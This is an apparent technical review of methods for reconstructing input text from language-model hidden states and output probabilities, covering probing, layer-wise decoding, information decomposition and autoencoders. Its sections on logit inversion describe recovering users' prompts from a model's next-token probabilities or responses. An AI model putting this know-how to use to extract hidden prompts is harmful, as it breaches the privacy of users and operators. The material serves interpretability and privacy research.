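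The comparison somewhat favours inflection, because there are only a few inflections but thousands of base forms, and most errors involved rare words. Selectivity for base forms was also close to zero. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the probes relied on surface features, but a reconstruction decoder can use those features too.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, each to predict either the token at a position or one of its neighbours. Some words consist of several tokens that mean little alone. Llama-2, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last token of such a word, or of a multi-token name like "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers, while at most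 other positions it declined much more gradually.

Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word. The drop was much weaker for the first and middle tokens of names, so they rule out the explanation that the probes had seen too few names in training. They also used the drop to search for such units automatically. In Wikipedia articles, 45% of the sequences found with Llama-2 were multi-token words or names, but only 5% of those found with Llama-3 were. The Llama-3 list included longer phrases, such as "gold medalists".

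*From Tokens to Words* (2024) supports the idea of a replacement. The researchers could usually decode the full word from the state at its last token after three to five layers, but they could not decode 23% of multi-token words at any layer.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in Llama-2-7B by splitting words that normally form a single token. For example, they split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model built a good representation of "poor" from its pieces but a bad one of "error". Because the second piece is the same in both words, any difference at that position must have arrived through attention. Busigin and Pinter took the output of one early attention step at "or" in "poor" and inserted it at "or" in "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final state 53% of the way towards that of the other word.

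They also tested pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Swapping the attention output now had almost no effect, but swapping the output of the feed-forward step in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last one. The same pattern appeared in twelve models. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

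A probe for "astern" may therefore fail at a layer where a decoder could identify "northeastern" and recover all four tokens at once. Erasure means that linear probes can no longer find the separate tokens, but a token-by-token search such as SIPIT can still recover them if it has the states at every position.

### From next-token probabilities back to the prompt

A model's output also contains a lot of information about its input. In the 2024 conference paper *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues introduced logit2text, which recovers prompts from next-token probabilities alone. To test whether these probabilities reflect distant words, they replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym. Far from the change, the likely tokens had almost the same probabilities as before, but the full list of probabilities still differed in many bits. The probabilities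 of unlikely tokens therefore contain information about the earlier text. The test doesn't show that this information is easy to recover, because even a tiny change in a number can flip several bits.

To build the decoder, Morris and colleagues took the logarithms of Llama-2's 32,000 probabilities, cut the list into 42 pieces, and converted each piece into a vector for the language model T5. They then trained T5 on 2.33 million instructions to write the prompt from these vectors. On new instructions of the same kind, the decoder reached a token F1 of 78 out of 100 and recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Exact matches fell to 10.5% for programming prompts from another collection and 6.3% for prompts from conversations with an assistant, so the decoder's success depends partly on how closely the text resembles its training data.

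Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that these probabilities are the last-token state in another form. Let h be the final state, after the model's last normalisation step, and let w(i) be the row of the output matrix for token i. The model computes the probability of the token as

p(i) = exp(w(i) · h) / Z

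where Z is the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Dividing one probability by another removes Z, and taking the logarithm gives

log p(i) − log p(j) = (w(i) − w(j)) · h

If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.2, for example, the left side is log 3, or about 1.10. Each difference gives a linear equation for h. Llama-2's final state has 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 independent equations determine it. Someone who doesn't know the output matrix can't solve them, but a trained decoder can use the differences directly.

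Inverting one set of probabilities therefore means reconstructing text from a single cell of the grid, the last-token state at the last layer. This inversion reached a token F1 of 78, whereas Rep2Text had a ROUGE-1 of only 0.40 at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. The two experiments used different models and texts, and instructions may be easier to guess than encyclopedia entries. Morris and colleagues also had more training examples and trained for 100 passes over the data instead of three. Still, their result is another reason to doubt that Rep2Text's scores decline with depth because information is lost.

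Nazir and colleagues improved on it by collecting the model's probabilities at each step as it continued writing. The table gives results for the base version of Llama-2 on the same kind of instructions. It includes output-to-prompt, an earlier method that uses only the text of about 64 responses.

| Method | Input to the decoder | Exact match (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities from 1 step | 26.6 | 77.8 |
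| Nazir and colleagues | Compressed probabilities from 1 step | 27.0 | 77.1 |
| Output-to-prompt | Text of about 64 responses | 41.0 | 83.8 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Compressed probabilities from 16 steps | 44.7 | 86.6 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Compressed probabilities from 32 steps | 51.2 | 89.0 |

The first two rows are almost the same, as the equations predict. The gain in the last two comes from reading more positions. Each token the model generates adds a column to the grid, and the state at the top of that column draws on the prompt again. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the response may not reveal some parts of the prompt until later on. The model may also repeat the prompt word for word, as the base version of Llama-2 often does. Exact matches after 32 steps were lower for the instruction-tuned Llama 3, at 32.6%.

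More recently, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, reconstructed prompts from single responses without using probabilities. They had the target model generate text from every token in its vocabulary, reversed the text and trained a new model on it to predict the previous token, followed by some fine-tuning on real prompts and responses. The new model did better than earlier methods on scores that compare tokens, but a response contains much less information than the probabilities behind it. For example, "What is the capital of Colombia?" and "Name Colombia's capital" can both lead to "Bogotá", and it's impossible to tell from that answer alone which one the user typed.

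## What happens when layers are added one after another?

In progressive inclusion, the decoder reads the same position throughout and gets one more layer at a time. Nazir and colleagues instead recovered more of a prompt by reading the model's output at more positions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a progressive inclusion experiment that reconstructs full texts. Researchers have run one for grammatical labels, and several recent systems read many layers at once.

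### The procedure

An experimenter first chooses a model, a set of texts and the positions to read. The last position alone is the most useful choice, because layer 0 is already enough when every position is present. The experimenter runs the texts through the model and stores the last-token states c(0), c(1), …, c(L). For each k, the decoder receives c(0) to c(k), combined in one of three ways:

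| Method | What the decoder receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | One long vector with the k + 1 states end to end | The decoder's first matrix grows with k |
| Weighted sum | One vector, s(0) × c(0) + … + s(k) × c(k), with learned weights s | The decoder may be unable to separate the layers again |
| One slot per layer | k + 1 vectors, which it reads like a sequence of tokens | The input gets longer as k rises |

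For Llama-3.1-8B, concatenating the embedding and all 32 layers gives 135,168 numbers. A matrix that compresses them to 4,096 numbers has 554 million weights, compared with 17 million for a single layer. A weighted sum needs only one more weight for each layer. *ReconSpan* (2026) describes a compromise between the two for a 24-layer model, which compresses each layer's state, averages the results within groups of 12, 6, 3 and 3 layers, and concatenates the four averages.

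The experimenter then trains a new decoder for each k, using the same texts and number of steps, and scores it on texts not used in training. Repeating this from several random starting points shows how much the score varies by chance. With three starting points, Llama-3.1-8B requires training 99 decoders. The experimenter then plots the score against k and, separately, the marginal gain from each layer.

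### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. They show which words of "The nurse called a doctor at noon" a decoder could recover from the last-token state at each layer if it decoded each layer separately and then pooled the words.

| Layer k | Words readable from layer k alone | Count | Count from layers 0 to k | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | noon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a, doctor, at, noon | 4 | 4 | 3 |
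| 2 | called, doctor, at | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | nurse, called | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | nurse | 1 | 6 | 0 |

From layer 1 to layer 4, the single-layer count falls from four words to one, while the cumulative count rises from four to six. Layer 3 alone is a worse source than layer 1, but it adds "nurse", which the decoder could not read from any earlier layer. The cumulative count can therefore rise even when deeper layers are worse sources on their own. A layer can also contain a readable word but add nothing to the count, as layer 4 does with "nurse", which the decoder already has from layer 3.

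Single-layer scores set a minimum for the cumulative curve. In the Llama-3.1-8B results of Zhao and colleagues, ROUGE-1 was 0.48 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 30. A decoder with layers 0 to 30 could use layer 10 alone, so it should be able to score at least 0.48. Zhao and colleagues never combined layers, so whether it could score higher is unknown.

### Why a trained decoder can get worse

An extra layer cannot make the best possible decoder worse, because the decoder can ignore it. This holds only for the metric used to choose the best decoder. Training usually minimises cross-entropy on the correct text, but papers tend to plot token F1 or ROUGE, which can fall slightly even when cross-entropy improves.

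Training also rarely finds the best decoder. Suppose there are 10,000 training texts and each new layer adds 4,096 numbers per text. Some of these numbers will match certain words by coincidence, and a decoder that relies on such matches will make mistakes on new texts. Tenney and colleagues blamed this kind of overfitting for the drops in their scores. State vectors also grow in magnitude with depth, so a deep layer can outweigh earlier ones if the experimenter adds or concatenates the states without normalising them.

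Combining sources can lower the score even when the method is fixed and needs no training. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) studies Mamba models, which replace attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that each layer updates after every token. For Mamba-2, a readout that combined the residual stream with the recurrent state beat the readout from either one alone on five of six kinds of task. On the sixth, it scored 0.231, compared with 0.237 for the recurrent state alone, because the weaker readout diluted the stronger one.

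The decoder still has all the earlier layers when a new one is added, so a dip in a cumulative curve is never evidence that the new layer has lost information. The dip must come from the decoder's training, the way it combines the layers, the choice of score, or chance.

### Cumulative scoring on BERT

Tenney and colleagues trained probes on eight labelling tasks, such as naming a word's part of speech or deciding whether two phrases refer to the same person. A probe saw only the states inside the phrases it had to label, so anything it used from the rest of the sentence had to have reached those positions through attention. For the word at position i, it received

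h(i) = γ × (s(0) × h(i, 0) + … + s(k) × h(i, k))

where h(i, l) is the state after layer l. The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the whole sum. The probes for different values of k are nearly the same size, which is an advantage of this method. But because all the weights have the same sign, a probe cannot subtract one layer from the next to isolate what a layer added to the residual stream.

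Tenney and colleagues call the marginal gain the differential score, Δ(k). They summarise it for each task as an "expected layer":

expected layer = (1 × Δ(1) + 2 × Δ(2) + … + L × Δ(L)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L))

For the invented example, the expected layer is (1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 1.6. The formula leaves out "noon", which is readable at layer 0, and "The", which the decoder never recovers. The result is roughly the average layer at which the decoder first gets an example right. It is approximate partly because F1 is not an average over examples and because drops in the score distort it. If the decoder lost one word at layer 4, the expected layer would fall from 1.6 to 1.0, even though nothing had changed in the first three layers.

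In BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions. Gains on grammatical tasks tended to come from a few layers, while gains on some semantic tasks were spread over nearly all layers.

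For many tasks, most of the gain in the 24-layer model came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to easy examples that a probe can get right from shallow statistics. But when a probe had all the layers, it gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. These results can both hold because if a label becomes readable at layer 3 and is clearest at layer 12, the marginal gain comes at layer 3 but the probe will give the most weight to layer 12. Similarly, a reconstruction curve that levels off early would show that the early layers are enough for the decoder, but not that it would mainly use them if it had all the layers.

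Adding layers can also change a probe's answer. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes that read only a few layers labelled "toronto" as a place. With more layers, they identified Toronto as the one being "smoked" and then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team.

### Does the order depend on the test sentences?

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced these results but questioned their interpretation. They sorted the test examples by context length, the number of words the label spans. For coreference, semantic roles and two other tasks, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

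Differences in context length can reverse a comparison between tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, grammatical relations always had a lower expected layer than named entities. But grammatical relations had the higher expected layer when their context lengths were 9 or more and those of named entities were 3 to 5. By varying the mix of lengths, the researchers could arrange seven tasks in 196 different orders.

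Other researchers have also doubted that each task belongs to its own part of the model. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found the evidence for this separation inconclusive. Their probe also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) studied a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*. They found that even part-of-speech information was spread over layers with different specialisations, and suggest combining layers may be more useful than choosing the best one.

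Text length could have a similar effect on reconstruction. In a long text, most words are far from the last position, and the model may need more layers to make them readable there. If names tended to come early in the test texts, they would seem to become readable at deeper layers than other words, even if the model processed all words the same way. An experimenter can check for this by plotting a separate curve for each distance from the end of the text.

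### Measuring what one layer adds

Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "call", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe on this layer would do worse than one on the word embeddings, because most words aren't ambiguous and their embeddings are enough to determine their part of speech. Comparing the two scores would suggest the layer is useless, even though it contains the information the embeddings lack.

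Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the probe both sources. If B is the baseline and R is the layer under study, they calculate

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance and the brackets mean concatenation. The 0 stands for a vector of zeros as long as R, so both probes have the same number of weights. If performance is the negative of the average surprise, the difference estimates the usable information that R adds to B:

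I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Here Y is the property the probe predicts. The marginal gain in progressive inclusion is the same quantity when Y is the whole text, B contains layers 0 to k−1, and R is layer k.

The method changes some conclusions about ELMo, the older model with two context layers. This table gives usable information in bits, with the word embeddings as the baseline:

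| Property | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Gain from adding layer 1 to baseline | Gain from adding layer 2 to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits when the probe also has the embeddings. About half of layer 1's advantage therefore came from information already in the embeddings. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that individual words are easier to recognise in layer 1. Hewitt and colleagues found a clearer case in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in its later layers because the share already available in the embeddings faded. The information added by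 context remained readable much deeper.

The first sentiment value falls from 0.18 to 0.17 bits when the baseline is added, even though the best probe could not do worse with the baseline than without it. Differences of 0.01 bits in this table may therefore come from rounding or imperfect training.

Conditional probing also requires training fewer decoders than a full sweep. To find out whether adding layer 20 lets a decoder recover words that it cannot recover from layer 10 alone, an experimenter could use layer 10 as the baseline and train just two decoders.

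### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an autoencoder that compresses a hidden state into ordinary text, using two adapted copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, estimates h from the description alone, whereas the decoders in the earlier experiments recovered the input text.

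The two copies train together to reduce the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt state. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error. Training was unstable without preparation, so the researchers first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text before each position.

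They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average state, so a reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The original system reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the system's description of the model's state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into states and added the difference to the model's own state. This changed the rhyme only about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this may be because the plan matters most at a layer the system doesn't read.

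Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good score shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the state. The description can still be wrong about what the state does in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions can contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right.

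### Reading 28 layers together

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether reading more layers improves the descriptions. Their basic verbaliser was trained to read only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Before changing it, they gave it states from other layers. For six of the test models that had learned to keep a word secret, it revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When they added a vector for a concept to the model's states at layer 12, the verbaliser also mentioned the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

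They then trained the version with one slot for each of layers 8 to 35, and it did better than the single-layer version on both tests. As they point out, the improvement on the added concepts is unsurprising because the new version reads layer 12 directly. On their other tests, it did about as well or better. These tests included working out a writer's native language from the descriptions and telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Both verbalisers started as copies of the same model, so decoder size is unlikely to explain the gains.

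The reconstructor still had to rebuild only the state at layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing also tried making it rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20, but saw no clear benefit. They suggest that the verbaliser may leave out useful information from other layers if including it doesn't help to rebuild layer 24. So where the 28-layer version did no better, the other layers may still contain information that the verbaliser wasn't trained to report. Comparing one layer with 28 also doesn't show which of the extra layers helped.

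Another version read layer 24 at 12 neighbouring positions. Its descriptions contained passages copied from the input, averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the basic version. Copying helps the verbaliser because a reconstructor given the right words can process them much as the original model did. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. Reading more positions had partly turned the autoencoder into a text reconstructor, though it wasn't trained to be one.

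### A reward model with four layers

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) combines layers for a different task. A language model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and a small network called a reward model uses the language model's hidden states to pick the solution most likely to be correct. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. AUROC is the chance that the reward model ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ± values are standard deviations over five training runs.

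| States read | Layers | Weights (millions) | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final step | Last | 2.12 | 86.11 ± 0.35 | 0.691 ± 0.005 |
| Final step | Last four | 3.69 | 86.28 ± 0.88 | 0.715 ± 0.015 |
| Every step | Last | 2.12 | 86.32 ± 1.08 | 0.714 ± 0.018 |
| Every step | Last four | 3.69 | 86.86 ± 0.74 | 0.724 ± 0.009 |

The reward model did best when it read four layers at every step, but its lead over reading one layer at every step is smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit of more layers is clearer when the model reads only the final step, where adding three layers raised AUROC by 0.024, about as much as adding all the earlier steps did.

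The four-layer versions also have 1.57 million more weights, because concatenation adds 6,144 inputs with 256 weights each. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the added layers from that of the extra weights. More weights don't always give a better result, since a version with 4.77 million weights that also took the text of the solutions as input reached only 86.23%.

### Full text from all layers at once

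The closest experiment to a full sweep is in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025). Hossain, Logan and colleagues took the memory that every layer of a Mamba model holds at the end of a text and loaded it into the matching layer of a second Mamba model, which they trained to reproduce the text. In the smallest model, each of the 24 layers stores 30,720 numbers, for a total of about 737,000.

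For that model, the ROUGE F1 score was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. The decoder left out words near the start up to six times as often as words near the end. For random strings of 256 number tokens, the score was 0.5. Lack of space is unlikely to explain this low score, because 256 arbitrary tokens take less than 4,400 bits even with Llama-3's larger vocabulary. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from the decoder rather than from missing information.

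Zhao and colleagues reached a ROUGE-1 of only 0.30 at 256 tokens using a single last-token state from Llama-3.2-3B. The number of layers can't be credited with the whole difference. Mamba's memory has to carry everything the model will need from the earlier text, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier positions. Hossain and colleagues also trained the whole decoder, not just an adapter.

They always used all the layers, so their results don't show how much each added layer helps. One could measure this by setting the memory of every layer above k to zero and training a new decoder for each k. This would be slow, since the decoder for their largest model, which has 48 layers, took several weeks to train on one graphics card. Other reconstruction experiments also don't measure the effect of adding layers. Nikolaou and colleagues, for instance, recovered exact prompts using all positions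 in one layer at a time.

### Controls for a sweep

A sweep should use a decoder of the same size and type for every k. The simplest way to keep the size constant is to give the decoder inputs for all the layers and set the unused ones to zero, as in conditional probing. The type should stay the same because Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of model family mattered more than the number of weights.

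Making the decoders equal in size isn't quite enough if zeros stand in for missing layers, because weights attached to zeros do nothing. When a real layer replaces the zeros, the decoder can use those weights, which may raise or lower its score. The experimenter can test for this by putting a second copy of layer 10 where layer 11 would go. A copy contains nothing new, so the best possible decoder would gain nothing from it. If the score still rises as much as it does with the real layer 11, the gain comes from easier training and not from anything specific to that layer. The experimenter can also use states from unrelated texts as filler to measure how much the score drops when the decoder has to learn to ignore a layer.

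The order of the layers matters as well. In the invented example, the experimenter could start at layer 4 and work down, or take all five layers and leave out one at a time:

| Layer | Words gained, starting from layer 0 | Words gained, starting from layer 4 | Words lost if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Layer 4 adds one word when it comes first and none when it comes last. Only layer 1 is indispensable, because the decoder can read "a" from no other layer. Every other word is readable from at least two layers, so leaving out any one of the other layers loses no words. The experimenter has to train a new decoder for each omission, since a decoder trained on five layers may fail when one is missing simply because it wasn't trained on such input.

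Random variation affects marginal gains more than the scores themselves. If each score varies by 0.01 between training runs, the difference between two scores varies by about 0.014, so a gain of 0.02 from one run per layer could easily be noise. Among the 32 gains in a sweep of Llama-3.1-8B, one or two would probably look significant at the usual 5% level even if no layer added anything.

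## How can distributed information be told from synthesised information?

If adding a layer raises a cumulative reconstruction score by more than random variation can explain, there are three possible reasons. The information may be distributed, so that the new layer holds part of the text that the decoder couldn't read from earlier layers. It may be synthesised, meaning the new layer combined earlier content or computed on it, and the decoder couldn't read the result before. Or the layers may hold copies of the same content, and the decoder makes fewer mistakes by averaging them.

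Averaging helps only if the copies are noisy. When a decoder is used to recover one word, everything else in the model's state acts as noise, even though the same text always produces the same states.

Information can also be distributed so that no single layer reveals any of it. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, like two coin flips. One layer holds a, and another holds a XOR b (the "exclusive or"), which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match.

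| First layer: a | Second layer: a XOR b | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Given either layer's number alone, b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A decoder with both numbers can work out b exactly by checking whether they differ. But a linear decoder would gain nothing from the second layer, just as logistic classifiers could not decode the scrambled nurse and king states.

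### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a text has four blanks, and each holds one of two equally likely words, such as "nurse" or "king". Four layers carry information about the blanks in one of these ways:

- **Separate parts:** each layer holds a different word.
- **Combined parts:** layer 1 holds the first word, and each later layer holds the XOR of two neighbouring words.
- **Synthesis:** each layer keeps the words from the layer before and adds a new one.
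- **Averaging:** every layer holds all four words, but a decoder reads each word correctly only 80% of the time, with independent errors.

The table shows how many of the four words a decoder gets right on average. Pure guessing gives 2.

| | Layers 1, 2, 3, 4 alone | Layers added one by one | Lost if layer 1, 2, 3 or 4 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
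| Combined parts | 2.5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Synthesis | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Averaging | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 3.2, 3.5, 3.7, 3.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

Three of the four cumulative curves are identical, so progressive inclusion alone can't distinguish these cases. The single-layer scores rise under synthesis and stay flat with separate parts. With combined parts, layers 2 to 4 look useless on their own, but removing one of them makes the decoder perform much worse.

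Averaging produces gains that shrink with each added layer, but the curve for distributed information can also level off, so individual words are more informative than the shape of the curve. If averaging explains why the decoder now gets "nurse" right, the decoder should already have favoured "nurse" slightly before the new layer was added. If the word was absent from the earlier layers, the decoder should have been guessing.

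The benefit of averaging also depends on how similar the noise is across layers. If the noise in each of n layers has variance σ² and the correlation between any two layers is ρ, then

noise variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the noise in each layer is independent, averaging four layers reduces its variance to a quarter. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the variance falls only to 92.5% of that of a single layer, and averaging more layers cannot bring it below 90%. Neighbouring layers probably share much of their noise because of the residual stream, so averaging cannot easily explain a large gain from adding the next layer.

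Sometimes all three sets of scores are the same for distributed and synthesised information. If each layer computed a new word and the next layer erased it, the scores would exactly match those for separate parts. Scores from a single position also can't distinguish a word that a layer computed from one that attention copied from another position.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a method for dividing up the information that several sources provide about a target. For two sources, here layers R1 and R2, there are four parts. Redundant information is available from either layer, and each layer may also have unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For a target T, such as a word in the text, the parts add up as follows:

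I(T; R1) = redundant + unique to R1

I(T; R2) = redundant + unique to R2

I(T; R1, R2) = redundant + unique to R1 + unique to R2 + synergistic

If the decoder already has R1, the marginal gain from R2 is the last line minus the first:

gain from R2 = unique to R2 + synergistic

A marginal gain therefore mixes two kinds of information. Subtracting the amount that R2 provides on its own gives

gain from R2 − I(T; R2) = synergistic − redundant

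If no part is negative, a layer that adds more information to R1 than it provides alone must have some synergy with R1. In the XOR example, the second layer alone provides 0 bits about b but adds 1 bit to the first, so the synergy is 1 bit. A difference of zero is ambiguous, because synergy and redundancy may cancel out.

Synergy is different from synthesis. In the XOR example, neither layer computes b, so the decoder has to compute it from both layers. If a later layer computed b and stored it, a decoder could read b from that layer alone.

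All four parts can be present at once. In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, the text is about a nurse, a king or a doctor, with equal probability. One layer shows only whether it is the doctor, and another shows only whether it is the king. Each layer provides 0.92 bits, and together they provide all 1.58 bits. By Williams and Beer's measure, 0.58 bits are redundant, because either layer narrows the three possibilities to at most two. Each layer also provides a third of a bit of unique information. The remaining third of a bit is synergistic, because both layers are needed to establish that the text is about the nurse.

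These values depend on how one measures redundancy, since three equations cannot determine four unknown parts. Williams and Beer take each possible value of the target, find the smallest amount of information that any source provides about it, and average these minimums. This measure can count independent information as redundant. If the target in the XOR example is the pair (a, b) instead of b, each layer provides 1 of the 2 bits, and the two bits are independent. Because each layer provides exactly 1 bit about every possible pair, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, instead of the expected 1 bit of unique information from each layer.

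Researchers have proposed many other measures, but Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that none can have all three of these desirable properties of ordinary information: parts are never negative, relabelling the values doesn't change the result, and the information about a compound target can be added up one component at a time.

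The difficulties grow with the number of layers. With three layers, the decomposition has 18 parts but only 7 equations to determine them, and with four it has 166 parts and 15 equations. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a case with three sources that hold a, b and a XOR b. If the target is all three values together, the sources provide 2 bits in total, but under some common assumptions the decomposition produces three parts of 1 bit each, which add up to 3 bits.

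Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, studies a problem that also arises in progressive inclusion, which is how to divide up the information that further layers add when a decoder already has some layers. One method decomposes the information from all the layers, discards the parts that the known layers already provide, and regroups the rest. The other fixes the values of the known layers, decomposes what the new layers provide, and averages over all values. Gutknecht proves that with three or more sources, the two methods cannot always agree unless some parts are allowed to be negative. The proof uses a source that carries no information about the target but determines which of two other sources is a copy of the target.

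The method has a more basic problem when applied to last-token states. From layer 1 on, each of these states almost certainly identifies the whole input, so if no part is negative, all the Shannon information about the text must be redundant. To find information that isn't redundant, an experimenter would have to measure usable information instead.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies a related decomposition to attention heads. The researchers ranked the heads in several models and found that synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. They compared heads in pairs because a full decomposition is intractable, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). The researchers measured synergy and redundancy that persist over time in the heads' activity, not information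 about the input text, so the results don't predict the shape of a reconstruction curve.

### Why recovering the input doesn't show synthesis

An experiment that reads all positions cannot show that a model synthesised its input text, because the text is already there at layer 0. If the words are easier to read at layer 10, the model has only changed their form. Researchers have to look for synthesis at a single position, or in facts that the text implies but doesn't state.

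Content that is new at one position may only have been moved there from another. For example, attention could have copied "nurse" into the state at "noon". The split words that Busigin and Pinter studied are better evidence. They swapped the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps between words, which let them distinguish moving "po" from combining it with "or".

Another test uses derived facts. The text "The capital of Germany is" doesn't contain "Berlin". If a decoder can read "Berlin" from the last-token state at layer 20 but not at layer 5, the model may have retrieved the answer in between. Again, only the usable information has increased. With the model's weights fixed, the text determines the answer, so layer 0 at all positions already contains all the Shannon information about it.

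The decoder might also supply the answer itself. If it reads "capital" and "Germany" from the state and has learned some geography, it can write "Berlin" even if the model never retrieved it. Li and colleagues similarly saw a decoder name the favourite foods of people the model had never encountered. To rule this out, an experimenter could train the decoder without examples about Germany, or teach the model invented facts that the decoder has never seen.

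In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) looked for derived answers using analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", where the answer, "peso", is absent from the input. They compressed the last-token states from the second half of the layers into one vector, then trained a network to convert that vector into a code that represents the concepts in the analogy.

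The code gives each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, each either 1 or −1. To link "Mexico" with "peso", the researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying the result by the "Mexico" vector again gives back "peso", because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. The code represents an analogy as roughly the sum of its two linked pairs, so the researchers can multiply that sum by the "Mexico" vector and look for the concept whose vector is closest to the result.

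On average across six models, the probe found the right answer 83% of the time. Llama 4 Scout gave the right next word in 8% of cases, often because it predicted a space first. In about half of the analogies, the answer wasn't among its five most likely tokens, but the probe still found the answer and the word it belongs to in 70% of these.

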